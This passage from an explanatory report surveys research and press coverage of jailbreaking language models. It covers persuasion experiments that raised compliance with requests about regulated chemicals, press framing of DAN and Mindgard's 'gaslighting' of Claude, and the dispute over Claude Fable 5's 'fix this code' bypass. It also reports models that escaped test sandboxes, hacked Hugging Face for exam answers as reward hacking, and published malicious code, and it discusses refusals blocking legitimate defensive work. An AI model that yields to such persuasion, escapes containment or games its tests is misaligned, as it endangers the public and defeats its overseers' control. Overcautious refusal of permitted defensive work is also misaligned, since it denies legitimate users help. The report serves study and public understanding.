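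A trick can change many individual answers and still make no difference on average. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Wharton group, compared a polite request with a command. The researchers asked GPT-4o 198 very hard science questions, 100 times each in each wording. The success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. Over the whole set, they found no significant difference between the two.

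The gains and losses cancelled out. The ten largest gains and ten largest losses listed in the report together shift the overall average by less than half a point. Some of the smaller changes on the list could be due to chance, since comparing 198 questions will turn up a few sizeable gaps that way, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 60 points over 100 tries.

Such swings can happen even if a model doesn't care how anyone speaks to it. When two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change to the prompt can determine which one the model gives. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) reports that adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers.

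People who use a chatbot see single answers rather than averages. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. Someone asks it, gets a wrong answer, adds a threat and tries again. Even if the threat does nothing, the second answer will be right half the time, and the threat will then seem to have worked. Hardly anyone adds a threat after a right answer, so people seldom see a threat followed by a worse answer. Refusals can mislead people in the same way, because a model may refuse a borderline request on one try and answer it on the next. Brin and the DAN users may have reported accurately what they saw but been wrong about the cause.

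### Persuasion and refusals

The best evidence about refusals comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026). The Wharton group worked with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes seven principles of persuasion, including deferring to authority, returning favours and following the crowd.

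The group's 2025 preprint, *Call Me A Jerk*, had tested persuasion on the older GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied 33.4% of the time without persuasion and 72.1% of the time with it.

The published study used three newer models that can reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated chemicals. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination of model, chemical, principle and type of prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another AI model graded the answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of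 two human raters.

Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for every model under every principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The controls make this much stronger evidence than a screenshot of a successful jailbreak, because neither a second try nor a longer prompt can explain the difference.

The researchers chose chemicals that the models had neither always refused nor always explained in an earlier trial, so 35.3% isn't the rate at which these models give out dangerous instructions in general. Dolan (2026) writes in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the figures count compliance "in some capacity", which would include partial answers. The grades also depended on how much detail an answer gave, which doesn't show whether the chemistry would work. The researchers call the three models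 "frontier", but all three are from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges.

Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, wrote that a persuasive prompt could "more than double the odds" of compliance. The odds calculated from the raw rates did not quite double. Many readers will also take "double the odds" to mean "twice as often", but compliance rose from about 35 conversations in 100 to about 51.

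None of this is strictly bargaining. Returning a favour comes closest, but the user does the favour first and the model has no obligation to return it. The study shows that models can be sensitive to persuasion, but not whether they would respond to a bribe or a threat.

### Why a model might respond like a person

Meincke and colleagues think imitation is the most plausible cause. In the text that models learn from, people defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently. A prompt with the same cues makes the same kind of response more likely. The researchers call this behaviour "parahuman" and don't think it requires the model to experience or understand anything.

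They add that post-training rewards polite and cooperative answers. That training might be the main reason models give in to pressure. In simulated emergency consultations, *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five ways of pressing a model to depart from medical guidelines. The models gave in between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, and no two tactics differed significantly. If each tactic drew on its own pattern in human writing, the results would probably vary more. A model with a general tendency to agree would give in to nearly any kind of pressure.

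But a habit of agreeing doesn't explain everything. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user mentions a survey of people who recommend it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. Both surveys make the user's wishes equally clear, so a model that was only agreeing with the user should respond to both. Imitation explains the difference better, because human writing has many examples of people following other people and very few of people following a poll of AIs.

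Imitation of human behaviour does not easily explain how models respond to the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone asks for something too large, waits for the refusal, then asks for what they wanted all along. Salespeople and charities sometimes use it, and in the original 1975 experiment it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried it on nine models, asking for critical opinions about types of institution. Claude Opus 5 gave an opinion 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

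The companies presumably train their models on similar human writing, so a difference this large more likely comes from post-training. Jordan also found that all nine models became less likely to give the opinion if the user had first asked a harmless question on the same topic, an effect that small talk doesn't usually have on people.

The remaining possibility is that models have something like social motives, such as wanting to be liked. The persuasion results fit this, but they would fit a good imitation of those motives equally well. During testing, some models' reasoning included the remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". A model could have learned to write that from people who were guarding against flattery. Zhou and Ackerman's results count against the simplest version of the idea, since offering models their stated preferences didn't improve their work. If a chatbot is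 a model playing a character, the character may also behave as if it had motives that the rest of the model lacks.

Compliance rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict that persuasion will work at least some of the time. Testing base models alongside the finished products made from them would show how much post-training contributes. Researchers could also look inside a model to see whether flattery and appeals to authority act through one general tendency to agree or through separate patterns, though even that wouldn't settle whether a model wants anything.

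### Whether newer models behave the same way

Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 points in the preliminary study and 16 points in the published one. Newer models seem harder to persuade, but the published study also used a harder request, so the gap overstates the improvement. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic, they tend to do the opposite of what the user wants, and compliance rates "plummet". *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar change in experiments on moral questions. Attributing a view to the model by calling it "your" view influenced older models strongly and newer ones much less.

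In data Jordan collected in August 2026, making a large request and then retreating to a smaller one still made four of Anthropic's models more likely to comply. The tactic did not make any model significantly more compliant with requests from public safety tests that the models sometimes refused.

Both this study and the persuasion study tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It complied more often under each of Cialdini's seven principles, but less often after a retreat from a larger request (13.8%) than when asked directly (29.8%). It therefore makes little sense to call a model persuadable without naming the technique and the request. None of these experiments included the most capable models available at the end of 2026. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

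## How the press tells jailbreak stories

Few people will read the persuasion experiments, so most of what the public hears about jailbreaking probably comes from the news. News stories are good evidence of what the press told people, but not of what readers came to believe, since a reader may remember only the headline or disbelieve the story. A handful of stories also can't show how often the press tells them a certain way, which would take a content analysis, in which researchers sort a large sample of articles by fixed rules.

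### An evil twin, threatened with death

DAN, the jailbreak character from Reddit, became news in February 2023, when version 5.0 added the threat of death. CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) said users could now "tap into its dark side" by "coercive methods" and compared ChatGPT to an "unwilling game show contestant". The Washington Post called DAN ChatGPT's "evil twin" in its headline. Futurism used the same phrase and wrote about twisting ChatGPT's arm.

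The Tom's Guide headline *ChatGPT's evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI* leaves it unclear whether the menace was in ChatGPT all along, because an evil twin is a second being and a dark side is part of the first. Neither phrase matches the account of DAN's inventor, Walker, who told the Post he hadn't been trying to turn ChatGPT evil.

DAN's answers to reporters were much milder than the headlines. When CNBC asked for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model, ChatGPT declined, but DAN praised Trump's "bold decisions". DAN also wrote a violent haiku, but ChatGPT refused to make it more violent. CNBC concluded that the jailbreak "works sporadically at best". Vice asked DAN for the worst word it knew and a government secret, and got neither.

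The articles also explained the technology. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that "these models aren't thinking" and that ChatGPT only predicts the most likely next word. Vice described ChatGPT as "merely a tool", but added that using DAN often felt like coaxing a person. People who read only the headlines got the drama without these explanations.

By April 2023, some coverage had a lighter tone. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) presented jailbreaking as a game with real dangers, which is closer to how the early jailbreakers described it to researchers.

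### "Gaslighting" Claude

The drama in press stories about jailbreaks was mostly about a made-up character in 2023, but in May 2026 it was about Claude itself. Robert Hart reported in The Verge that researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had "gaslit" Claude into producing forbidden material, including instructions for making explosives. To gaslight someone is to manipulate them until they doubt their own memory or judgement, so the word implies that Claude has a mind that someone can undermine. Hart followed this report with a column on hackers who exploit chatbots' "personalities".

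Mindgard's staff talk this way too. They told The Verge that their work can be more like psychology than computer science, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian retelling of the column. Mindgard's chief executive compared the researchers to interrogators who study suspects to find the ones who give in to flattery, pressure or persistence. Mindgard specialises in such tests, so the comparison also advertises its skills.

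Hart was careful about this vocabulary, pointing out that people already use psychological words for things without minds, such as cancers, stubborn stains and a computer's memory. Hart adds that AI models aren't conscious, but that companies deliberately give them different personalities, which users recognise by instinct. Those personalities weaken the comparison with stains, because a chatbot, unlike a stain, apologises, calls itself "I" and seems to change its mind. Readers may well take "gaslit" more literally than "stubborn". Dnevnik.hr kept Hart's caution, but put it near the end of an article with a headline about AI falling for psychological tricks.

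"Gaslit" describes what the researchers did more accurately than what happened to Claude. People can type what a manipulative person would say to a victim, and the persuasion experiments suggest that such wording can make a forbidden answer more likely. But the answer doesn't show that the model came to doubt anything. "Persuaded" would have given readers nearly as much information while assuming less.

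In February 2023, CNBC quoted a Reddit user who loved "how people are gaslighting an AI". The word was then a joke among people playing with a new technology, but by 2026 journalists were using "gaslighting" to report professional security work.

Readers don't always accept a headline's framing. In a PieFed forum discussion of Hart's report, titled *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*, one person objected, "It's a text generation machine, you cannot gaslight that." Another questioned whether the answer was dangerous at all, joking about the lengths people will go to to avoid visiting their local library. Two comments are too few to measure public opinion.

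### What a jailbreak is supposed to prove

Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, treated DAN as a way around ChatGPT's "woke" rules. The creator of DAN 6.0 gave Vice a similar reason for making it, complaining of "sociopolitical biases" in ChatGPT. In this reading, guardrails are political censorship and a jailbreak shows what has been censored.

Vice took the opposite view, that the rules only kept the chatbot from lying and from harming marginalised groups. Its best argument was that a model without such rules wouldn't be neutral, because it has learned the biases of the internet. ChatGPT had once answered, for example, that a person should be tortured if they came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. DAN's answers are also poor evidence of what ChatGPT "really" thinks. According to the Post, they included claims that the CIA killed President Kennedy and that runaway AI would arrive on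 December 21, 2045, at 11:11 a.m.

Vice's defence of the rules went too far, because refusing to list a politician's good points protects nobody from a lie or a slur. People can reasonably object to such refusals. Testing whether they also favoured one side would require making the same request about politicians from both parties, and CNBC reported asking only about Trump.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement for faster AI development, drew a different lesson. In a post in June 2026, the month the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models over a jailbreak, he treated jailbreaks as proof that safety research had failed. His view has some support. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice in 2023 that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited". In June 2026, Willison (2026) was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a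 class of attacks that researchers had described in 2023.

But a single success doesn't show how much work the jailbreak took or how much it unlocked. Willison notes that Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. Davies said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking a model looks "super easy" on Twitter and can look very hard in the companies' own papers. Davies's team had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks, report them and help fix them. If every jailbreak found through this kind of safety research counted as a failure, the field would look worse as it searched more thoroughly.

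Other coverage is about who does the jailbreaking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals "Jailbreak" AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* has criminals in its headline, but the article quotes a security manager, Callie Guenther, saying that the "primary drive" of jailbreaking communities was exploration. It also reports that most of the custom chatbots sold to criminals just connected to jailbroken public ones.

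Criminals do get past safeguards, but coverage can make them sound more skilled than they are. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* opens by reporting that attackers are "getting good at tricking" language models. It then quotes Cisco Talos's finding that simply claiming to have permission usually worked. That is arguably worse news, because it means criminals don't need much skill to get past the safeguards.

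The opposite portrait shows jailbreakers protecting the public. The headline of LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek retelling of a spring 2026 Guardian feature, describes people who "break" AI "to save us". The article focuses on Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology and reports successful jailbreaks to AI companies. Tagliabue was euphoric after getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and was in tears the next day. He said spending hours manipulating something that answers back affects anyone who isn't a sociopath.

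This portrait fits Tagliabue and Davies's team, but a jailbreak protects the public only if somebody fixes the weakness, or at least if people learn not to rely on the safeguard. A prompt posted for applause may reach people who want to misuse it before the company responds. LiFO itself mentions that some members of online jailbreaking communities have much darker motives.

### Jailbreaks and escapes

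In the summer of 2026, reporters began to use prison language such as "escape" and "breakout" for cases in which a model reaches computer systems it should not, without being asked. A jailbreak, by contrast, requires a person to carry it out.

The best-known case became public in July. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could attack software. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

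Nobody had jailbroken these models. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* explains that OpenAI had already suspended, temporarily, the restrictions that make its public models refuse to hack. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reports that companies often do this to measure everything a model can do. A podcast page, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, puts jailbreaks and sandboxes together in its title but notes that the recent escapes happened in tests with the guardrails off.

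Some coverage also used "jailbreak" for models that escaped. The headline of Sina's *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构* (2026) refers to frequent "jailbreak" (越狱) incidents, meaning that models got out of test environments. In Hindustan Times' *When the genie escaped the AI cage*, an unnamed security expert says that the AI "had not plotted a jailbreak". Both uses are closer to the word's ordinary meaning than the technical one is, since a chatbot that writes malware for a user hasn't escaped from anything. Someone who knows only the technical meaning could read the Sina headline and think that users had tricked the models.

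The press also uses "escape" for several kinds of failure. Writing for people who run technology in schools, Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*. The sorting is informal, but it separates events that had little in common.

| Case | What happened | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Models broke out through an unknown flaw | A trusted service connected to the sandbox |
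| Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular | The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but it did | A wrong setting and a misunderstanding between the companies |
| Coding tools such as Cursor | The model stayed in its sandbox but wrote something that a program outside then ran | The program outside |
| An Anthropic study in November | Researchers set a trap and measured how often models escaped | None, because it was a planned experiment |

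The expert in the Hindustan Times blamed the OpenAI case entirely on the engineers' failure to lock the digital doors. The Anthropic incidents suggest that the model matters too. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again*, compares what three models did after they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued the attack, while an unreleased research model stopped. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package. According to Miner, 15 real systems ran the package in about an hour.

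"Went rogue", which appeared in several headlines about OpenAI's models, misleads in the opposite direction, because it suggests a rebellion. Manoj Menon, who runs an advisory firm in Singapore, told the Hindustan Times that the models' behavior was "textbook reward hacking", meaning that they got a high score by a route their makers hadn't intended, and compared them to students cheating in an exam. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) is a better headline than one that uses "rogue" or "jailbreak", because it conveys that something serious happened and who was responsible, without implying that the model wanted freedom.

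Confusing the two kinds of event can also confuse cause and effect. Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Admits AI Model Went Rogue in 'Unprecedented Cyber Incident'* goes straight from a sandbox escape by Anthropic's Mythos model in April to the US government's June order against Anthropic's models. It leaves out the jailbreak behind the order, so a reader could easily conclude that the escape caused it. It also omits that Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, as Gold reports. The surprise was that the model then emailed a researcher.

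The remedies differ too. Companies can make jailbreaks harder with better training and classifiers, but preventing escapes also takes tighter isolation and closer monitoring. In the OpenAI case, the attacking models had run without their usual restrictions, and refusals hindered the victim, Hugging Face. According to the Hindustan Times, when Hugging Face tried to study the attack with leading Western models, they refused because the material contained harmful code, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

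### A naughty child, a guard dog and a chemical leak

In an August 2026 newsletter, Cisco Talos described three stories that people could tell about the escapes, and how people would respond to each. In the first, the AI is a clever, naughty child who has sneaked out. People are amused and a little disapproving, and they ask for better "parenting", meaning guardrails. In the second, a breeder's highly intelligent guard dogs get past the fences and menace local businesses. People ask whether anyone should trust the breeder, and whether the law should regulate such animals strictly. In the third, a company's new chemical leaks and pollutes the surrounding area. People talk about negligence, duty of care and who pays for the damage.

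The newsletter's writer thinks no metaphor is right or wrong, but sees the release as "a failure of engineering and foresight", which is closest to the chemical leak metaphor.

The coverage has traces of all three stories. Clement Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face, called it "mind-blowing" that the attack on his company had happened autonomously, and his remark has some of the first story's admiration. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, thinks the word "sandbox" brings to mind a safe place for "unruly toddlers", and objects that the prisoner is now "a lock-picking specialist". The word "rogue" fits the guard dog story, and Mondaq's "containment failure" fits the leak story.

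The responses are less closely linked to the images than the newsletter suggests. It lists regulation under both the dog and the chemical, so those two stories may lead to similar policies. Mondaq's article has the title that most suggests a leak, but it ends by advising customers to ask AI companies how they restrict network access during tests. The newsletter offers no evidence that the images change what people want done, and experiments would be needed to test this.

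Each image also leaves something out. The chemical comparison omits that the model worked out where the exam answers were and stole passwords to get them. The child and dog comparisons suggest that the model's temperament caused the trouble, although OpenAI itself had switched off the restrictions. None of the three describes a jailbreak, because none includes an outsider, such as someone who talks the child into leaving or opens the gate for the dog.

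## The 2026 ban on Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over the word "jailbreak"

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after hearing that researchers had jailbroken one of them. Officials treated the finding as a threat to national security. Anthropic called it minor, and the only outside expert known to have read the research thought the model had worked as intended. They were all describing the same report, so the episode shows how differently people use the word "jailbreak" when the consequences are serious.

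### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it to a few trusted partners for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when a request involves a sensitive area such as hacking or biological weapons.

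Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by GeekWire. Amazon was an unlikely source of the complaint because it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. The Decoder reports that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns with the administration.

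On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls. The order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

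The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports this account. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat. Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic announced a fix 18 days later, so its only real choice within 90 minutes was probably whether to withdraw the model.

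The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

### One report, several descriptions

The fullest public account of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and the models did. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

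On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company's June 30 account added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris mentions, because people often test a patch by trying the attack and checking that it fails. A defender would call such a script a test, but an attacker could run it against an unpatched system.

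| Who | Description of the finding | What went wrong, on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chief executive, as reported | Information useful for cyberattacks | A public model gave dangerous help |
| Sacks, for the administration | A jailbreak, found by a trusted partner | The guardrails failed and Anthropic wouldn't repair them |
| Anthropic, June 12 | "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" | One small gap, of a kind every model has |
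| Anthropic, June 30 | A "bypass" involving routine defensive work | A request got past a deliberately overcautious filter |
| Moussouris | Requests to fix code and test the fixes | Nothing, unless it was Fable's first refusal |

The finding could be a cause for worry because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker might be able to use the same steps to look for weaknesses in other people's code. Anthropic answered that attackers could already do this. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

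Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. About 100 security professionals, who had less at stake, made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. However, Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what other models could do than of what Amazon had found.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as replacing "jailbreak" with the softer "bypass". In a footnote to its June 30 post, Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms and says it will use "jailbreak" from then on. But it describes Amazon's finding as a "reported technique" and a "reported bypass", and uses "jailbreak" mainly when discussing the subject in general. Techzine's observation is fair, though Anthropic's wording may be unintentional.

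### What Moussouris wrote

News outlets gave conflicting impressions of whether Moussouris thought there had been a jailbreak. Kahn's article in Fortune reports her as writing that "the jailbreak Amazon discovered was simple". The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), also uses "jailbreak" in its own voice, but reports her as saying that this was just "the model working as intended". The Miami Herald relays a nearly opposite remark, which she reportedly made to the Washington Examiner, that the technique was a way to bypass Fable's guardrails and reach the broader capabilities of Mythos.

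Her original post never uses the word "jailbreak", which was the reporters' word. She begins by calling the Amazon paper research on "guardrail bypass techniques", which may be how the paper describes itself. Further down, she rejects that description. She writes that defenders need to be able to ask a model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and test them, and adds, "That is not a guardrail bypass."

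Moussouris argues that the prompts worked because they were legitimate requests. If so, Fable's mistake was its initial refusal to review the code. In a later post, she complains about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

The argument is persuasive about the danger but less so about whether "jailbreak" is the right word. Fable refused a request, the researchers reworded it, and Fable then did much the same work. That is a successful jailbreak by the British survey's broad definition, which counted anyone who tried to get an answer after a refusal. Moussouris instead addresses whether Fable gave out anything it should have withheld.

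Other commentators took her side. Willison put "jailbreak" in quotation marks and pointed out that coding models are meant to fix bugs. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "There was no jailbreak", but he still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

### Pliny's claim and the rival definitions

Like Amazon's researchers, the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable's safeguards, announcing soon after the release that Fable 5 was "liberated". VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed this and found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The article adds that pushing a model past a refusal in conversation isn't the same as defeating the separate classifiers that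 check for high-risk requests.

Pliny and Anthropic could both be right, because they were applying different tests. If any forbidden output counts as a jailbreak, one answer that the model would normally refuse is enough. Microsoft's threat researchers use a definition that is about as broad. According to Kumari's *Explained*, they call any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail a jailbreak, and say that the consequences depend on what those safeguards were for. Anthropic's own general definition, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, would also cover a case in which only the model's trained refusal failed.

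Definitions at the other end require a broad failure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reserves "universal" for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards on a wide variety of harmful requests, and describes the Fable case as "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. It gives DAN as an example, because early users could attach the DAN prompt to almost any question.

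A company's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model and a user's claim to have jailbroken it can therefore both be true at once. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, citing thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US and British governments and outside firms. Yet according to CNAS, Anthropic had also reported in the documentation for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had developed a jailbreak within hours. The jailbreak worked in single exchanges at first, and the institute extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

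By the broad definition, then, Fable 5 was already jailbroken when it came out. Anyone who had read the documentation would have learned little from hearing in June that somebody had found "a jailbreak", unless they were also told what kind.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's answer to that question depends on how its classifiers work. The company wants them to block requests for serious help with hacking, but attackers and defenders use the same skills, and classifiers make mistakes. If they blocked only clearly harmful requests, some harmful requests that looked innocent would get through. Anthropic therefore sets them to block many probably harmless requests too. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

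A wide margin annoys honest users, who get refusals they don't deserve. In return, a user who finds a way to fool the classifier slightly may get only as far as the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something in the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request, but doesn't reach the core behaviour that the classifiers are there to stop.
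- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can't do much else with them.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. In its June 12 statement, it had used "narrow" to mean only that the jailbreak wasn't universal. "Minor" had become a separate, lower grade, which readers comparing the two posts could easily miss.

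The distinction helps explain the Amazon case. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is listed as low-risk, but Anthropic still blocks a large share of these requests as part of the margin. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is listed as benign, and the classifiers aren't meant to block it at all. The researchers' first request fell into the low-risk category and their second into the benign one, although both involved finding the same bugs.

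The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to call "minor", because the July list includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Anthropic expects to block. Anthropic's case for calling it minor therefore depends less on what Fable did than on the fact that weaker models could do it too.

The fortress metaphor describes this poorly because it implies that anyone who gets over the wall has access to what it protects. Fable's classifiers leave a wide safety margin, so someone can get past them without reaching anything harmful. A headline saying that someone got past the safeguards is accurate whether or not they reached anything harmful.

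### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was, and governments had no agreed threshold for acting on one. Anthropic proposed to fill both gaps with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published as an early draft in July. The scale has five levels, CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic modeled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software.

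| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
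| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted finder | Already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however high it would score on the other axes. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level, for instance because the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it.

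Two of the axes sound alike but measure different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows a lot about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be with language models. A jailbreak that any beginner could use to get useless advice would score low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find Log4Shell. The capability gain is high because, in Anthropic's example, no other tool can find the flaw. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, one of the other three axes, which lowers the total. But the draft lets the assessor raise the level when a single output is dangerous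 enough by itself, and it gives a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example.

If someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the result is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, so the only difference is the tools available to everyone else.

Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0 by this method, a rating that would support what Anthropic had been arguing since June 12. The finding might have looked fairly bad on the other axes, because the key request was three ordinary words, worked on more than one flaw, and was in headlines within days, although turning the output into scripts took manual work. But none of that would count if other models could do the same, as Anthropic's tests indicate.

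### Criticism, and what became of the scale

The main reason to be wary of Anthropic's jailbreak scale is that it comes from a company whose own models it rates. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an otherwise sympathetic commentary, argues that a scale owned by such companies will lack credibility, just as a scale for software flaws would if software makers graded their own. Techzine similarly sees Anthropic as trying to set the rules for its whole industry. Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but most of these companies also sell AI models or access to them.

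The rule that a level can only go up gives some protection against a company that wants to play down its failures, but it doesn't protect the first step. If assessors decide that the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends there, and that decision depends on which other models and tools they choose for comparison.

The moving baseline causes another problem. If a jailbreak counts for nothing when a less protected model can do the same, the weakest safeguards on the market help determine how serious everybody else's failures look. Safeguards differ a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, run on four frontier models, found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Anthropic's rule is reasonable for judging how much danger one more jailbreak adds, but a low score doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

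Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for leaving out where a model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. CVSS had a similar weakness, and according to the commentary, the US government no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The commentary's author prefers a broader scoring system from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and discloses being a founding member of that project.

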